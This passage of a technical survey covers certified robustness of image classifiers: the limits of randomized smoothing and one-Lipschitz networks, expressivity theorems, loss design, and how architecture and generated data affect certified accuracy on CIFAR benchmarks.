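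The result isn't a strict certificate, although the paper describes it as a formal guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's actual votes. One theorem bounds the error of converting the Gaussian to a Dirichlet, but the bound contains an unspecified constant and assumes the scores vary little. No theorem bounds the error of the linear approximation, which is justified only for small perturbations, while noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 28.

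The paper's own results show how large the error can be. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, direct sampling at σ = 0.5 certified 8.4% of images at radius 0, while LBS reported 85.4%. Both figures are meant to count images for which the correct label wins more than half of the noisy votes. Direct sampling measures those votes with 100,000 real passes through the network, so if the two networks are the same, the LBS bound is wrong for most of the images. The LBS scores are high because they describe a linear approximation of the network, which is far more stable under noise than the network itself.

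## What can a one-Lipschitz network represent?

The one-Lipschitz constraint doesn't limit which labels a classifier can assign. If an ordinary network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its scores by L gives a one-Lipschitz function. The labels and clean accuracy stay the same, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is largest. The constraint does limit how closely a network can match a function's values. For example, no one-Lipschitz function can stay close to x² between −10 and 10, where the slope of x² reaches 20.

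Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, use this argument against the common belief that one-Lipschitz networks are less expressive. To illustrate it, they trained a one-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it reproduced 99.96% of the labels.

Rescaling also divides the margins by L, so tiny certified radii stay tiny. A useful one-Lipschitz network must classify inputs correctly with large margins. This requires that a suitable function exists, that the chosen architecture can approximate it, and that training finds it.

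### Separated classes allow large certificates

Suppose that two classes, A and B, lie at least 2R apart. Let dist(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest point of A, and define

f(x) = ½ · (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)).

If x moves by some length, its distances to A and B each change by at most that length, so f, which is half the difference between them, is one-Lipschitz. At a point of A, the distance to A is zero and the distance to B is at least 2R, so f(x) is at least R. At a point of B, f(x) is at most −R. If the sign of f decides the label, no perturbation shorter than |f(x)| can change it, so f certifies radius R at every point of both classes.

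If some point in A is exactly 2R from some point in B, no classifier can certify a radius larger than R at every point. Balls of a larger radius around those two points would overlap, and an image in the overlap would need two labels.

The construction also works for more than two classes. Each class gets its own score, with that class as A and all the others together as B. Each score is one-Lipschitz, so half the margin is a valid certificate, as in smoothing. For each image in the data, this certificate equals half the distance to the nearest image of another class.

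*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) proves a similar result and measures these distances. The nearest image of another class is at least 4.06 away for 95% of MNIST images and at least 4.58 away for 95% of CIFAR-10 images. A suitable function could therefore certify a radius of 2.29 for 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, 16 times the usual benchmark radius of 36/255.

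This shows that the Lipschitz constraint doesn't prevent large certificates on a given set of images, but it is much weaker evidence about new images. The function above gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour in the data, and comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise objects. Huster and colleagues expect their own version to generalize poorly too. If A and B contained every possible image of each class, f would also label new images correctly, but nobody can write down these sets, and they would contain closer pairs than a sample of 50,000 images does.

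Béthune and colleagues start from a decision boundary instead of a set of images. The best one-Lipschitz score for a given boundary between two classes is the signed distance to it, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary, which is the largest radius possible for that boundary, even without the one-Lipschitz constraint. Brau and colleagues call such classifiers signed distance classifiers. The radii can still be small if the most accurate boundary passes close to many images.

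Béthune and colleagues quote Huster and colleagues as an example of the belief they dispute, but the two papers mostly agree. Both prove that good one-Lipschitz classifiers exist. The limits that Huster and colleagues describe apply to ReLU networks certified by multiplying the norms of their layers.

### Why plain ReLU networks fall short

The absolute value |x| is one-Lipschitz and equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network that computes it this way has weight matrices (1, −1)ᵀ and (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 2. Scaling both matrices down to norm 1 gives a network that computes |x|/2.

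Huster and colleagues prove that no plain ReLU network does better under the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any coordinate. Along any line through the input space, they add up the sizes of all the changes in the network's slope and the absolute slopes at the two ends. ReLU can't increase this total, and a product bound of k limits it to 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has absolute value 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2. The sine function is also one-Lipschitz, but its slope keeps changing, so the required k grows without limit as the network matches more waves.

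The extension of this result to L2 relies on the false claim that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its L∞ norm, which is the largest row sum of absolute values. The column (1, 1)ᵀ is a counterexample, with an L∞ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of about 1.414.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives a different proof for L2. It covers a plain stack of layers with spectral norms of at most 1 and nondecreasing activations that act on each coordinate separately. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network must be a linear function. No layer can lengthen the gradient during backpropagation, so a gradient of length 1 at the input requires every layer to preserve its length. ReLU does this only if every unit that affects the output stays active, in which case it acts as the identity on those units.

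Anil and colleagues also measured how far short different activations fall. They chose pairs of distributions for which the best one-Lipschitz function is a high-dimensional cone, and for which that function's average values on the two distributions differ by exactly 1. They then trained networks to make this difference as large as possible:

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
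|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

MaxMin networks with enough layers can reproduce a full sort, so the gap between the last two rows comes from limited depth or from training.

The theorem doesn't apply to residual layers. The convex potential layer described earlier uses ReLU, and in one dimension it can compute −|x| exactly.

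### What sorting networks can approximate

Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks can approximate every one-Lipschitz function with a single output, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. They use a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximating continuous functions. It requires a family of one-Lipschitz functions with two properties:

- The family contains the larger and the smaller of any two of its members, taken point by point.
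- For any two points x and y, and any two values no farther apart than x and y are, some member takes those values at x and y.

We want a member that is within a small error ε of the target function everywhere. Given a point x, for every other point y we can choose a member that agrees with the target at both x and y. By continuity, this member is at most ε below the target in some neighbourhood of y. The set of inputs is closed and bounded, so finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it, and the maximum of the corresponding members is at most ε below the target everywhere. This maximum still agrees with the target at x, so it is at most ε above the target near x. We can repeat this for finitely many points x whose neighbourhoods cover the inputs, and the minimum of the results is a member within ε of the target everywhere.

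A single linear layer can fit any values that the one-Lipschitz condition allows at two points. A network can compute the maximum of two others by running them side by side, sorting their two outputs and keeping the larger. This construction depends on the weight limits. Anil and colleagues require each row of the first matrix to have an L2 length of at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of the later matrices to sum to at most 1. Placing two networks side by side doesn't change these row lengths or sums, so the combined network still meets both conditions.

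The construction fails with spectral norms. If two networks both output x, their combined output is the vector (x, x), which changes by 1.414 times as much as x does. The layers would have to shrink both copies to compensate, which would reduce the slope of their maximum. Anil and colleagues therefore left open whether GroupSort networks with spectral-norm limits can approximate every one-Lipschitz function, although in experiments they found no function that such networks failed to fit.

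The networks in the theorem still give valid L2 certificates of half the margin, because each output is one-Lipschitz in the L2 distance between inputs. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a paper on solving differential equations, notes that the whole score vector of such a network with K outputs may move up to √K times as far as the input, but this doesn't invalidate the certificate. By approximating each class score separately, these networks can therefore come as close as desired to the radii that the separation of the classes allows. Béthune and colleagues use the theorem to show that a network with zero error exists for any two separated classes, but their experiments use orthogonal layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Anil and colleagues also prefer spectral-norm limits in practice because the networks are often easier to train.

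### A function that MaxMin cannot represent

In Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, a simple zigzag separates the two kinds of limits. The N-function rises with slope 1, falls with slope −1 between −½ and ½, and then rises with slope 1 again. It equals

max(min(x + 1, −x), x − 1),

so the networks in Anil and colleagues' theorem can represent it exactly. MaxMin networks whose layers are all one-Lipschitz in L2 can't do so on the whole number line.

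The proof relies on writing MaxMin as a rotation, an absolute value and another rotation. The first absolute value that has any effect folds the line at some point x₀. Two inputs at equal distances on either side of x₀ get the same value in the folded coordinate, so the layer loses a fixed share of the distance between them, however far apart they are. Later layers can't restore the lost distance. But the N-function shortens the distance between distant inputs by only 2 units in total, a share that becomes negligible as that distance grows.

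The argument is much weaker on a bounded range such as pixel values. The N-function's values at −3 and 3 differ by 4, while the points are 6 apart, so a fold at the centre could shorten the distance by a third without contradiction. On this interval, Prach and Lampert have only experimental evidence. Their three-layer MaxMin networks still failed to fit the function after 1,000 epochs.

The N-activation has a zigzag shape with two bends, whose positions are learned. Networks that use it can represent every one-Lipschitz function with one input and one output whose graph consists of finitely many straight pieces. For a function with k bends, two units per layer and k + 5 linear layers are enough.

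This extra expressivity made little difference in image classifiers. When Prach and Lampert replaced MaxMin with the N-activation in networks with AOL, CPL and SOC layers on three datasets, certified accuracy at radius 36/255 changed by between −0.6 and +0.9 percentage points. The N-activation's starting values mattered more. With AOL layers on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 60.7% when the activation started out equivalent to MaxMin and 51.2% when it started out as the identity. Both networks can represent the same functions, so the difference came from training.

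### Residual networks and several outputs

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove similar results for residual layers of the CPL type. Such a layer can sort two numbers exactly. With W = (−1, 1)/√2, it turns (x, y) into

(x + ReLU(y − x), y − ReLU(y − x)),

which is the larger number followed by the smaller. Networks of these layers can therefore build maxima and minima and approximate every one-Lipschitz function with one output.

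The first theorem allows any width and depth, but it doesn't limit the norm of the linear map before the first residual layer. It only requires the network as a whole to be one-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce. Existing CPL networks limit that map's norm to 1, so the theorem doesn't show that these networks can approximate every one-Lipschitz function.

The second theorem gives explicit limits for every layer and a fixed width of d + 3 for d inputs, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. The network carries a copy of the input through all its layers and keeps running maxima and minima in the three extra coordinates. It computes one linear piece of the function at a time, so the number of layers grows with the number of pieces. The added linear maps between the residual layers aren't all one-Lipschitz in L2, although the network as a whole is.

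The problem is still open for functions with several outputs. Murari and colleagues show that their residual networks can approximate any such one-Lipschitz function, but the approximating networks may exceed the Lipschitz limit. The proof based on maxima fails here because the coordinate-wise maximum of two one-Lipschitz functions may not be one-Lipschitz. For example, (x, 0) and (0, x) are both one-Lipschitz functions of x, but for positive x their maximum is (x, x), which moves about 1.414 times as far as x. This gap affects classifiers whose certificates divide the margin by √2, since those certificates require a Lipschitz limit on the whole score vector.

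### Attention

None of these constructions uses attention. Standard dot-product attention, as noted earlier, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so rescaling can't make it one-Lipschitz.

Given the three numbers 0, t and −t, attention replaces the first with a weighted average of all three. Each number's weight is proportional to the exponential of its product with the first. When the first number is 0, the weights are equal and the average is 0. If the first number rises by a tiny amount h, the weights shift towards t and the average rises by about h · (1 + 2t²)/3. The slope at 0 is therefore 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100.

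The softmax function turns the products into weights. By itself, it has a Lipschitz constant of only ½, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves.

Pixel values are bounded, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on signals that Lipschitz layers compute from images. But this constant grows with the square of the signal's size, so the certificates would be small. The theorems above show that a network without attention can approximate any one-Lipschitz score, though it may need to be larger or may be harder to train.

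### How large must a robust network be?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of a model that fits noisy data closely. With n training examples, d input dimensions and P parameters, the constant L must be at least of the order of

√(nd/P),

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the quality of the fit. A model with about n parameters may fit the data, but its constant is then at least about √d. Keeping L constant requires about nd parameters.

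The theorem assumes that:

- the parameters have a limited size and the model changes smoothly with them;
- the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average on nearly all of them;
- the labels contain noise, and the model's average squared error on the training data is below the noise level.

Suppose each label is randomly 1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches one of the two label values with probability only about exp(−d/L²), so it fits all n examples with probability about exp(−nd/L²). A model with P parameters can represent roughly exp(P) distinguishable functions, so P must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit all the examples.

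The bound is nearly the best possible. A sum of n small bumps, one centred on each training example, fits any labels with a constant L and n(d + 1) parameters.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this speculative. They count 14 million images, whereas the usual thousand-class training set has about 1.3 million. The right dimension is also unclear because images don't vary freely in every pixel. They assume an effective dimension of around 2,000 but also cite an estimate of about 40. With 1.3 million images, nd (the number of images times the dimension) ranges from about 50 million for a dimension of 40 to nearly 200 billion if every pixel value counts as a dimension.

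The radii in current benchmarks require far fewer parameters. The law assumes units in which training images lie about 1 apart, so a constant L means robustness to perturbations comparable to the distance between images. If images are a distance D apart and the target radius is r, L can be about D/r, and the requirement drops from nd to nd · (r/D)². For CIFAR-10, nd is 154 million. With r = 36/255 and D = 4.58, the distance measured by Huster and colleagues, about 150,000 parameters satisfy the bound. Most pairs of images are farther apart, which lowers the number. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the Lipschitz networks compared earlier have tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, so the law doesn't explain why they certify so few images at small radii.

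The noise assumption also limits how far the law applies to classifiers. A network can classify new images well without fitting the noise in its training labels, which is why Prach and Lampert set the law aside. Later papers extend the law in other ways. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the limit on parameter size, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) addresses the condition on the inputs, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) addresses models with several outputs.

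### Flat pieces and round corners

A network may also need extra parameters to make its certificates tight. Leino (2023) proves in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce is also the boundary of some Lipschitz function that certifies exactly the robust points. But networks with ReLU, MaxMin or N-activations are piecewise linear, which means they consist of flat pieces joined at creases, and they generally cannot achieve this exact certification.

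Suppose one class occupies the corner where x and y are both negative, and the other class occupies the rest of the plane. The one-Lipschitz score max(x, y) is zero exactly on the boundary between them. At the point (3, 4), the score certifies a radius of 4, but the nearest boundary point is the corner itself, at distance 5. The certificate falls short because points with equal scores lie on straight lines, whereas points at equal distance from the corner form an arc. Including a third linear piece, (x + y)/√2, in the maximum leaves the boundary unchanged and raises the certified radius at (3, 4) to 4.95.

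The loss grows when more walls meet at the corner. Leino considers d perpendicular walls, a target radius ε, and a cube with sides of length ε just outside the corner. A score with one flat piece per wall certifies no point inside the cube. In two dimensions, 79% of the cube is within ε of the corner, so only the other 21% is robust but uncertified. In ten dimensions, only 0.25% is within ε of the corner, so nearly all of the cube is robust but uncertified. More flat pieces can round off the corner, but the number needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of walls.

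Leino recommends smooth activations for this reason. But the cube is a thought experiment, and the size of the loss in a real network depends on how many images lie near sharp corners of its decision boundary.

### What smoothing can represent

Smoothed classifiers face a similar limit. The probit of a vote share p(x) is Φ⁻¹(p(x)), and as shown earlier, its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, and their labels have vote shares p and p′, then

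Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(p′) ≤ D/σ.

With D = 1 and σ = 0.5, the two images' labels can't both get more than 84% of their votes. With σ = 1, the limit is 69%. Multiplying the inequality by σ shows that the two certified radii add up to at most D, which holds for any classifier that gives the images different labels. The probit limit therefore rules out confident votes close to a boundary, but it doesn't rule out any certificate that another method could provide.

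Smoothing can also come close to the largest possible radii on a given set of images. For example, the base classifier could return the label of the nearest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. If two of these images are 4.58 apart, noise with σ = 0.25 moves one closer to the other with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁰. Even if all 45,000 images of other classes were that close, the vote would be almost unanimous, and the exact radius would be about 1.98, compared with a maximum of 2.29. Sampling couldn't establish this radius, because 100,000 noisy copies certify at most 0.95 at this noise level. Like the one-Lipschitz function built from distances, this classifier would do poorly on new images.

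Because smoothing averages over a wide area, it can shrink or remove a class region that the base classifier gets exactly right. Suppose a class occupies a flat slab between two regions of another class. If the slab is thinner than 1.35σ, fewer than half of the noisy copies stay inside it, even for an image at its centre, so the smoothed classifier never predicts that class.

Smoothing does more harm to regions that are narrow in many directions. Suppose a class occupies a ball of radius 20 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28, so almost every noisy copy of the central image falls outside the ball, and the smoothed classifier mislabels even this image. The one-Lipschitz score "20 minus the distance to the centre" certifies the same image at radius 20.

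In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Mohapatra and colleagues prove that smoothing shrinks a sufficiently narrow cone-shaped region by an amount proportional to σ. This scaling holds because a cone looks the same at every magnification, so doubling σ doubles every distance in the picture. In two dimensions, for example, the tip of a right-angled wedge recedes by 0.77σ.

These examples assume that the base classifier's regions are fixed. Training on noisy images can offset some of the shrinkage by widening a thin class's region in the base classifier, but only where the wider region doesn't include too many noisy copies of images from neighbouring classes.

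## Why do one-Lipschitz networks lose clean accuracy, and how much has been recovered?

The one-Lipschitz constraint limits the combined margin of images from different classes. As noted earlier, the certified radii of two correctly labelled images from different classes add up to at most the distance D between them. In a one-Lipschitz network, each radius is the margin divided by √2, so the two margins add up to at most √2·D. An ordinary network can raise both margins by scaling up its weights, but the constraint prevents this, so a larger margin for one image may mean a smaller margin, or a wrong label, for another.

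For example, suppose nine cats are at 0 on a line, one dog is at 0.2 and ten dogs are at 2. The sign of a one-Lipschitz score f decides the label, with positive values for cats. The score f(x) = 1 − x gives 19 of the 20 animals a certified radius of 1 but mislabels the dog at 0.2. A score that labels every animal correctly must be negative at 0.2 and therefore below 0.2 at 0, so the cats' certified radii fall from 1 to less than 0.2. Switching to such a score raises clean accuracy from 95% to 100% but lowers the share of animals certified at radius 0.5 from 95% to at most 50%.

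Real images of different classes are much farther apart. Most CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, so distance alone doesn't explain low scores at a radius of 36/255. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, offer another explanation, which is that many features that help to classify new images are very small. They split CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained an ordinary network and a one-Lipschitz network on images that kept only some of the components:

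| Components kept | Share of variance (%) | Ordinary network, clean accuracy (%) | One-Lipschitz network, certified at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100 | 94 | 62 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 |
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |

Principal components 513 to 3,072 hold 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy with them because it can amplify small differences. A one-Lipschitz network can't amplify these differences, so they produce small margins. It could still use them to choose labels, but a loss that rewards large margins leads it to use larger features instead, even where those are less reliable.

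Prach and Lampert also construct problems in which this effect is extreme. In their construction for 50,000 training examples, each input has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are random signs, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number, so an ordinary classifier can read the label from its sign. A tiny perturbation erases this coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the label of each of 4.2 million sign patterns, of which the training data cover at most 1.2%. A perfect robust classifier exists, but no learning algorithm achieves a robust accuracy of 51% on average over these problems. The effect seems much milder on CIFAR-10.

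### How the loss distributes the margin

The hinge loss is max(0, m − M), where the margin M is the true class's score minus the highest other score. The loss is zero once M reaches m, so raising m favours larger certified radii over clean accuracy.

Cross-entropy never reaches zero. With two classes, a score f and a label y of 1 or −1, it is

log(1 + exp(−τ·y·f)).

The factor τ matters little for an ordinary network, which can scale its own scores, but a great deal for a one-Lipschitz network. At the usual τ = 1, the loss gradient with respect to the score for an image with y·f = 0.5 is 76% as large as for an image on the decision boundary. At τ = 16 it is only 0.07% as large, so training concentrates on images that are misclassified or close to the boundary.

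Béthune and colleagues show that as τ approaches 0, minimizing the loss maximizes the average of y·f, which is the average certified radius with misclassified images counted as negative. They prove that the resulting classifier can misclassify nearly half of all images even if the classes don't overlap. As τ grows, the network approaches the highest possible training accuracy. They attribute part of the poor accuracy in earlier papers to the default τ = 1. With a tuned loss, their small one-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images. They also use the HKR loss, −y·f + α·max(0, m − y·f), where raising α puts more weight on the hinge term relative to the average radius.

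For more than two classes, the paper on almost-orthogonal layers by Prach and Lampert uses cross-entropy with an offset u and a temperature t:

t · CE(softmax((s − u·y)/t), y).

Here s is the vector of scores, and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The offset lowers the true class's score before the softmax, so the network has to beat its rivals by an extra u. The temperature sets how quickly the loss fades beyond that point. The paper's standard setting is u = √2, which corresponds to a certified radius of 1, with t = 1/4. Changing both together in the smallest AOL network gave these results on CIFAR-10:

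| Radius matching the offset (u/√2) | Temperature | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | At 72/255 (%) | At 108/255 (%) | At 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1/64 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

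The loss can account for almost all of the difference between the largest CPL and AOL networks. CPL XL's clean accuracy is 78.5%, and it certifies 64.4%, 48.0% and 33.0% at the three smaller radii. AOL Large's clean accuracy is 71.6%, and it certifies 64.0%, 56.4% and 49.0%. With the second setting in the table, the small AOL network comes within 1.5 points of all four CPL XL figures, and with the third it comes within 1.5 points of all four AOL Large figures. The 16-point gap at 108/255 is therefore poor evidence that one type of layer is better.

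In their later paper, Prach and Lampert trained a single one-Lipschitz architecture to either 93.2% clean accuracy with nothing certified or 76.8% with 61.7% certified at radius 36/255, changing only the loss. The loss divides the network's scores by their standard deviation plus a constant. When the constant is zero, the size of the scores does not affect the loss, so training does not push margins to grow in absolute terms. When the constant is 0.1, the size does affect the loss, and training favors larger margins. No value of the constant gave both good clean accuracy and good certified accuracy.

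### Losses that include the certificate

GloRo training, from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, adds an extra class for "not certified". Its score is the highest that any rival class could reach relative to the top class within the target radius ε. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, this is at most the rival's score plus √2·L·ε. If the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.5 and L is 1, using this bound gives the extra class a score of 0.78 at ε = 0.2, so the image is certified. At ε = 0.5 it scores 1.21, the highest of all the classes, so the image is not certified. Cross-entropy over all the classes trains the network to lower the rivals' scores or its Lipschitz constant.

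The extra class depends only on the strongest rival. EMMA, the loss introduced with LiResNet, instead raises every rival's score by the amount it could gain within a certain radius, so each rival provides a training signal. For each rival, this is the radius the network can already certify, capped at the target radius, so the adjustments start small and grow during training.

Another option, certificate regularization, subtracts γ·max(M, 0) from the cross-entropy, which rewards extra margin at the same rate however large the margin already is. Lai and colleagues object that the term's gradient with respect to the true class's predicted probability grows without limit as that probability approaches 1. Its gradient with respect to the scores stays constant, but the cross-entropy gradient fades as the margin grows, so images with large margins still influence training at the expense of the others.

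Their alternative, logit annealing, is

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the true class's probability after an offset of 2 and a temperature T of 0.75, and β is 5. The factor (1 − p)^β reduces the loss for images with large margins. With two classes, an image on the decision boundary keeps 71% of its loss, one with a margin of 0.8 keeps 40%, and one with a margin of 2 keeps 3%.

The median certified radius on CIFAR-100 was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. For a LiResNet trained with generated data on CIFAR-10, logit annealing raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 53.1% to 54.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 86.7%. It's unclear how much the annealing itself contributes, because the loss also includes an offset and a temperature. Varying β between 1 and 7 changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by only 0.24 points,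 and Lai and colleagues don't report results for β = 0, which would switch annealing off.

### Do these networks underfit?

In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that one-Lipschitz networks have too little capacity. LiResNet gained little beyond a dozen blocks and 512 channels, and at that size it couldn't overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. They suspect that small slack in each layer's Lipschitz bound multiplies with depth, over-constraining very deep networks. Adding large dense layers, which tend to make ordinary networks overfit, improved LiResNet's test results.

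Prach and Lampert trained two one-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation (the usual random cropping and flipping of training images). One of them, made of dense AOL layers, certified nearly every CIFAR-10 training image at a radius of 1 but did much worse on test images. Béthune and colleagues also showed that such networks can memorize a training set, by fitting one to random labels. These results are compatible with findings of underfitting, since augmentation and shorter training can make a network underfit images that it could eventually fit. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity isn't the current bottleneck, though they expect larger models to help once there is far more data.

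Lai and colleagues give a theoretical argument for limited capacity based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random noise. To compute it, assign each training image a random sign, find the function whose values correlate best with the signs, and average this correlation over many random assignments. The argument also uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a mislabelled image, 0 for a margin of at least τ, and falls in a straight line in between. (This τ is a margin, not the factor in the cross-entropy above.) With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training images,

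average ramp loss in training ≥ P − 2R − 3·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where P is the network's error rate on new images and R is the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses. Lai and colleagues then bound R by L/τ times the average length of an image. They reason that a small L makes R small, which keeps the training loss high and prevents the network from increasing its margins indefinitely.

The inequality is a standard generalization bound with its terms rearranged. It shows that if R is small, the training loss can't be far below the test error. This rules out severe overfitting but not good performance. For instance, if P is zero, the training loss can be zero too.

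The bound on R is also too loose to show that R is small. R is at most ½ because the ramp loss lies between 0 and 1. With L = 1 and τ = 1, the bound is about 28, which is the L2 norm of a CIFAR-10 image whose root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5.

Prach and Lampert's experiment suggests that R is large. A certified radius of 1 requires a margin of √2, so with τ = √2 their dense network had a training ramp loss close to zero, yet it made many errors on test images. For the inequality to hold, R must be at least about half the test error. Lai and colleagues are right that margins can't grow forever, but the distances between images already limit them, so the case for their loss rests on its test results.

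### Changes to the architecture

Hu, Leino and colleagues improved LiResNet step by step and measured certified accuracy at 36/255 after each change:

| Change | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Add eight dense layers near the end | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| Orthogonalize the layers between the convolutions and the dense layers | 74.5 | 44.9 |
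| Replace the eight dense layers with CHORD layers | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| Improve the generated data | 78.1 | 50.1 |

CHORD layers are orthogonal dense layers that apply the Cholesky method to I + V, where V is a free matrix, so they start out close to the identity. Together, all the steps raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.1% to 87.0%. Using sixteen dense layers instead of eight added only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, and a substitute for attention that mixes distant pixels added at most 0.3 points.

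The type of dense layer made a moderate difference. With everything else fixed, CHORD and matrix-exponential layers both reached 78.1% on CIFAR-10, Cayley layers 77.2%, ordinary dense layers with a GloRo penalty 77.0%, and AOL layers 75.4%. CHORD trained faster than the other two orthogonal types, matrix-exponential and Cayley.

In the step-by-step table, the gains add up to 5.6 points from the architecture and 2.5 from the data, but the starting model already used generated images. When Hu and colleagues trained the final architecture on real images alone, it certified 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 39.0% on CIFAR-100, slightly less than the original LiResNet with generated data. The new layers thus seem to help little without the extra images.

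### Generated images

The extra images came from diffusion models trained on the same training sets as the classifiers. Hu and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated images in each training batch:

| Real to generated | CIFAR-10, certified at 36/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, certified at 36/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| 1 to 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| 1 to 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
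| Generated only | 75.4 | 47.6 |

Even training on generated images alone beat training on the real images by six points on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues think this is because generated images are easier to classify on average, so the network wastes less capacity on outliers and ambiguous images. They report that training accuracy rises faster on generated images, which supports this. A simpler explanation, and one that fits Prach and Lampert's results better, is that a larger variety of images reduces overfitting.

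The ratio test can't distinguish between these explanations because it changes both the difficulty and the number of distinct images. It may also change the amount of computation. Lai and colleagues, who follow the same recipe, add 768 generated images to every 256 real ones, so each training step processes four times as many images.

The filter for generated images is another confounder. Hu and colleagues discarded the 20% of images that a separate classifier found least consistent with their labels. That classifier had been pretrained on 940 million photographs, so some information from outside CIFAR entered the training data. On CIFAR-10, at a ratio of 1 to 1, filtering added only 0.3 to 0.4 points, and a better diffusion model added 0.5 to 0.6. On CIFAR-100, where the diffusion model produces more images that don't match their labels, filtering added 1.1 to 1.2 points. Most of the gain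 from generated data would therefore probably remain without the filter.

### What doubling the data adds

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of real data by training one-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five points. More computation on the same data helped much less. Convolutional and dense networks performed about equally well after long training, which suggests that architecture matters less here than in ordinary image classification.

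They suggest that accuracy may depend on the distance from a test image to the nearest training image. This distance shrinks very slowly as training images are added, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number. They estimate that it would take at least 10³¹ training images for a typical test image to have one within a distance of about 1.

Generated images raise accuracy less than the same number of real ones would if each doubling of the training set kept adding five points. Adding a million real images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 would be more than four doublings, for a gain of about 22 points. In the ratio test, adding at least a million generated images raised accuracy by 8.9 points. Part of the shortfall may arise because the gain per doubling has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Prach and Lampert also found that the gains from generated data eventually shrink if the one-Lipschitz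 network stays the same size.

### Wider networks

LipNeXt shows what happens when the network grows as well. Hu and colleagues report these results for 32-layer models on CIFAR-10:

| Parameters (millions) | Generated data | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | At 72/255 (%) | At 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
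| 256 | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
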